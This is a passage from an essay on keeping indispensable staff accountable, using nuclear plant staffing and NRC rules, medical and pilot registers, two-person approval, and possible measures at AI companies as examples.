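Departures also vary from year to year. At 7% turnover, there is about a 7% chance that six or more of the 42 will leave in a given year. That could use up all three spare operators before the manager has dismissed anyone.

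Spare operators are expensive, but much less so than a shutdown. If each costs $250,000 a year, three cost $750,000, which is less than the hypothetical plant described earlier would lose in one day of closure. Some plants still run short, probably in part because the salaries appear in every year's budget, while the cost of tolerating a violation appears only if there is an accident.

Most American plants probably have some reserve now. In June 2025 the country had about 3,600 active licensed power reactor operators, according to NRC's *Operator Licensing*. With more than 90 reactors, that averages nearly 80 operators for a two-reactor plant, compared with the 30 that Peach Bottom's rules required for six crews. Some of these people presumably work mainly in other jobs, and some plants may still be short. Even so, a manager who says she cannot lose one operator should have to support the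 claim with her roster.

Cross-training is cheaper than hiring because it lets existing staff cover for one another. The IAEA's *Managing human resources in the nuclear power industry* (2003), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, recommends job rotation, mentoring and succession planning, as well as working with trade unions to broaden employees' skills. One warning sign it lists is experienced staff who think newcomers should learn the job on their own, the way they did. The evidence for these recommendations is weak because it comes from plants that found them useful, with no comparison group.

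The organisation needs the expert to teach a colleague, but doing so reduces his power. Crozier's mechanics had good reason to refuse. A manager can make teaching part of the job and base some of the expert's pay on it, but she also needs to check that it has worked. She can't be confident in written instructions for an unreliable pump, for example, until someone else has used them while the expert was away.

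American bank examiners have long encouraged banks to have staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year. The main purpose is to expose fraud that needs constant attention to stay hidden, but the absence also shows whether the bank can manage without the person who is away. The manager can therefore learn whether that person is really indispensable without first having to dismiss them.

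### Needing fewer licensed people

A plant can also change how many people with scarce skills it needs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new licensing route for reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Applicants using it can propose their own staffing without the exemption that the older routes required (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026).

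Smaller crews do not necessarily make discipline easier. Under the eCFR, once the NRC has approved a plant's staffing plan, the plant must maintain that level of staffing until it permanently closes. A company that proposes the smallest crew it can justify saves on wages, but that crew size becomes its new legal minimum. Each removal also takes away a larger share of a small crew. If a plant has ten licensed people, removing three leaves it with 30% fewer.

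For the older type of large reactor, the NRC looks for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) tells reviewers to consider how far a Part 53 plant needs to meet this criterion. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 crews working 40 hours each, so five crews leave only 0.8 of a crew to cover holidays, illness and training.

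Some new reactor designs could shorten the time it takes to replace an operator. If a plant's safety case does not rely on human action to deal with an accident, the plant can use "generally licensed" operators, who do not need individual licences, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. The NRC instead approves the plant's training and examination programme. The general licence stops applying once someone no longer holds a post that may involve working the controls (CustomsMobile's *Cessation of individual applicability* (2026)), so these operators still cannot take it with them when they leave.

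A proposed rule for microreactors, which are very small factory-built reactors, could theoretically let one licensed operator run a whole fleet remotely, according to genathekernel's newsletter article *NRC Part 57*. In a fleet of thirty sites, losing that operator could affect every site at once, but one spare operator could also cover them all, so a reserve would cost very little per reactor. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

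Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that the NRC wants to add flexibility for licensing control-room staff, which may give existing plants more freedom too. Managers will find it easier to replace operators if the change speeds up licensing, but each remaining operator may become harder to dismiss if it mainly lets plants run with fewer of them.

### Deciding in advance to stop

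A plant with no reserve staff can still credibly threaten dismissal if everyone believes it would rather close than keep a violator. Staff will find that hard to believe if a manager has to make the decision at the time, with $1 million a day at stake. A rule fixed in advance makes the threat more credible by taking the decision away from the manager.

American reactors already stop under rules of this kind. Their operating licences state which safety equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. If a plant cannot meet one of these conditions and has no other permitted response, the standard rule requires it to begin shutting down within one hour and reach cold shutdown within 37 hours. The standard rules on crews allow a shift to be one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, while the plant finds a replacement.

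A similar rule for conduct might require that anyone who knowingly disables an alarm leave the roster that day, even if the plant then has to close. The plant loses nothing as long as everyone obeys the rule. But if one of the five operators is reckless enough to break it, the plant closes for fourteen months, and whoever agreed to the rule will have to justify it to the owners.

Managers will look for ways round a rule that requires them to remove people for deliberate violations, such as amending it or calling a disabled alarm a maintenance problem. Such a rule is harder to apply than an equipment rule, because someone has to judge whether a violation was deliberate, whereas a pump either reaches full flow or doesn't. The rule would therefore work better if someone outside the plant's management made that judgement within a few days.

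An organisation can reduce the disruption of removing key staff by planning for it. The FAA had a plan ready for handling half its normal traffic when its controllers walked out, and a hospital could decide beforehand which operations to postpone and where to send emergencies if it suspended a surgeon. Such a plan makes the threat of removal more credible, even if the hospital never uses it.

A regulator can suspend a licence or close a site without the owners' agreement, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. However, regulators depend on experienced people too, and the NRC has been losing staff faster than normal. In May 2026 one of its commissioners told a congressional hearing that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget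 proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. A plant's managers can rely less on the regulator to act if the inspectors who would notice a problem have left.

### Registers that follow people to the next job

A register makes it harder to escape the effects of a dismissal by changing employers, because the next employer can use it to find out what happened at the last one.

The US National Practitioner Data Bank has collected reports about doctors since 1990. A hospital must report a doctor if it restricts their right to practise there for more than 30 days because of their competence or conduct. It must also report a doctor who gives up that right while under investigation or to avoid an investigation. State licensing boards report their own sanctions, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies to practise there and every two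 years afterwards. The public cannot see entries about named doctors.

Hospitals appear to report far fewer doctors to the data bank than its designers expected. The consumer group Public Citizen found in 2009 that 49% of hospitals had reported no doctors in the data bank's first 17 years. The government had predicted 5,000 hospital reports a year, but the average was about 650.

Many of the 49% of hospitals that filed no reports may have had no reportable cases. A small hospital that has one every 20 years on average has a 43% chance of having none in 17 years. The gap between the 5,000 reports predicted and the 650 filed is more worrying, although the prediction may have been wrong. Hospitals can also lawfully avoid reporting a surgeon by suspending him for 30 days instead of 31, or by letting him leave before anyone opens an investigation.

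The Pilot Records Database does a similar job for American pilots. Congress ordered it after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009. The captain had failed several flight tests, and the airline did not know about all of them. In 2019, before the FAA had issued the final rule, an Atlas Air cargo flight crashed in Texas, killing three people. The NTSB found that the first officer had hidden his training failures from the airline, and listed the FAA's delay in setting up the database as a contributing factor. The FAA issued the rule in 2021.

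Airlines must now report each pilot's training and test results, disciplinary action related to flying, and departure. The FAA adds its own records of failed tests and enforcement action to the database, and an airline must review a new pilot's file before letting the pilot fly. Both crashes suggest that this information is useful, but they don't show how many accidents the database has prevented.

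A register can only pass on what an employer wrote down. A similar file on Holland, the bomber pilot at Fairchild, would have looked excellent, because he had passed every check ride and his reprimands were never put in writing.

Even a register with many gaps could deter people. Suppose that, in the earlier wage condition, the employer dismisses readily (q = 0.5), and that finding a job takes two years on average for someone with an entry and a month for anyone else. Let X be a worker's wage minus the burden of complying. If he is dismissed, he loses about 0.08X without an entry and about 1.80X with one. To deter him, the average of these losses, weighted by how often employers report, must be at least 20.

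| Share of dismissals reported | Necessary wage, in thousands of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| None | 253 |
| One in ten | 89 |
| Half | 31 |
| All | 21 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first half of the reports. This assumes that gaps in reporting occur at random, which they probably don't. The hospital that most needs a surgeon is the least likely to dismiss him, and if it never does, he has little reason to fear the register. Hospitals may also become more reluctant to act if a long suspension could end someone's career and lead to a lawsuit.

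Registers can also harm innocent people. If 5% of 1,000 entries are wrong, and each adds nearly two years to someone's search for work, 50 people lose about 96 years of work in total. People can dispute their records in both American registers, and airlines are not allowed to report disciplinary action that was later overturned because the pilot was not at fault. These protections help less if an employer that retaliated against a whistleblower also decides whether to overturn its own decision. The threat of an entry would give that employer more power over everyone else who might complain.

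### Making one person less dangerous

An organisation that cannot remove someone who breaks the rules may still be able to limit what that person can do alone. This would weaken the argument about indispensable people, which is based on the assumption that safety depends on their good conduct.

Under two-person approval, a system carries out a dangerous action only after a second person has agreed to it. Armed forces use this for nuclear weapons, and banks use it for large payments. The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, who had worked as one, copied many secret files. In the five-person plant, an operator might need a colleague's code to switch off an alarm. This costs much less than hiring a sixth operator, and it works equally well however good the operator is.

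Requiring a colleague's approval does little good if colleagues approve requests without reading them. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 30% of requests unread. An operator who asks one reviewer has a 30% chance of getting an unread approval, but if he can ask three in turn, his chance rises to 66%. The system should therefore choose the reviewer and record refusals. The IAEA lists multiple signatures as a symptom of bad management when nobody knows what each signature means, because everyone then feels less responsible.

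Two-person approval can also increase dependence. If only two people understand a system and each is absent 10% of the time, they cannot approve anything 19% of the time. With a third qualified person, this falls to about 3%. Two-person approval therefore still requires some cross-training.

In an emergency, nobody should have to find a colleague before shutting down a reactor. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, part of the new licensing rules, requires a design that lets licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work. It makes sense to let one person stop the reactor but require two to disable a protection or restart it.

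The same rule requires the plant to show automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. An alarm might not count as a safety system, but a similar display would prevent an operator from silencing an alarm secretly. That might be enough to deter someone who cares what his colleagues think, but it wouldn't stop a crew who all want the alarm off.

Giving more people access can weaken security. If each person who can copy a secret file has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with ten people and 22% with fifty. Cross-training is safer if the extra people can approve someone else's action but cannot act alone. However, requiring a second person does not always improve security. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and crashed the aircraft in 2015, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times.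 German airlines dropped the practice two years later, arguing that it meant opening the secure cockpit door more often.

### What AI companies could copy

Two-person approval would be the easiest remedy for AI companies to adopt, and some already have. In 2023 Anthropic proposed that nobody at a frontier AI company should have permanent access to its critical systems, and that employees should ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. In May 2025 it said that two people had to authorise access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. xAI has promised extra checks on changes to Grok's instructions. But there is no regular outside evidence that these controls also bind senior staff, especially the engineers who built them and may know how to get round them.

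AI companies have also tried deciding in advance when they would stop. METR proposed this in 2023, and several companies have published policies that link precautions to what their models can do. These policies, like Amodei's proposed law, are mostly about dangerous models, so they would not settle what to do with an engineer who repeatedly bypasses security. A company can also change its own policy.

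A reserve of staff is harder to plan when the law sets no minimum staffing level. For each critical system, an AI company could list everyone who can run it and everyone who could learn to within three months, much like the nuclear baseline that British sites keep. It could then test that reserve by sending the lead engineer on holiday for two weeks in the middle of a training run. Anthropic's recent transfers of engineers may have given it some reserve, but it has not published such a list or the results of such a test.

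A register of AI researchers would be the most controversial remedy, and no detailed proposal for one seems to exist. It would reduce the advantage researchers get from being able to join a rival within a day. But if OpenAI could write the entries itself, every other company would see OpenAI's side of its unresolved dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed.

A fairer register would list people only for deliberately breaching a written safety procedure, and only after an independent panel had heard both sides. It would probably contain very few names. AI companies would first have to agree on which procedures count, and give outsiders enough access to judge whether someone broke them.
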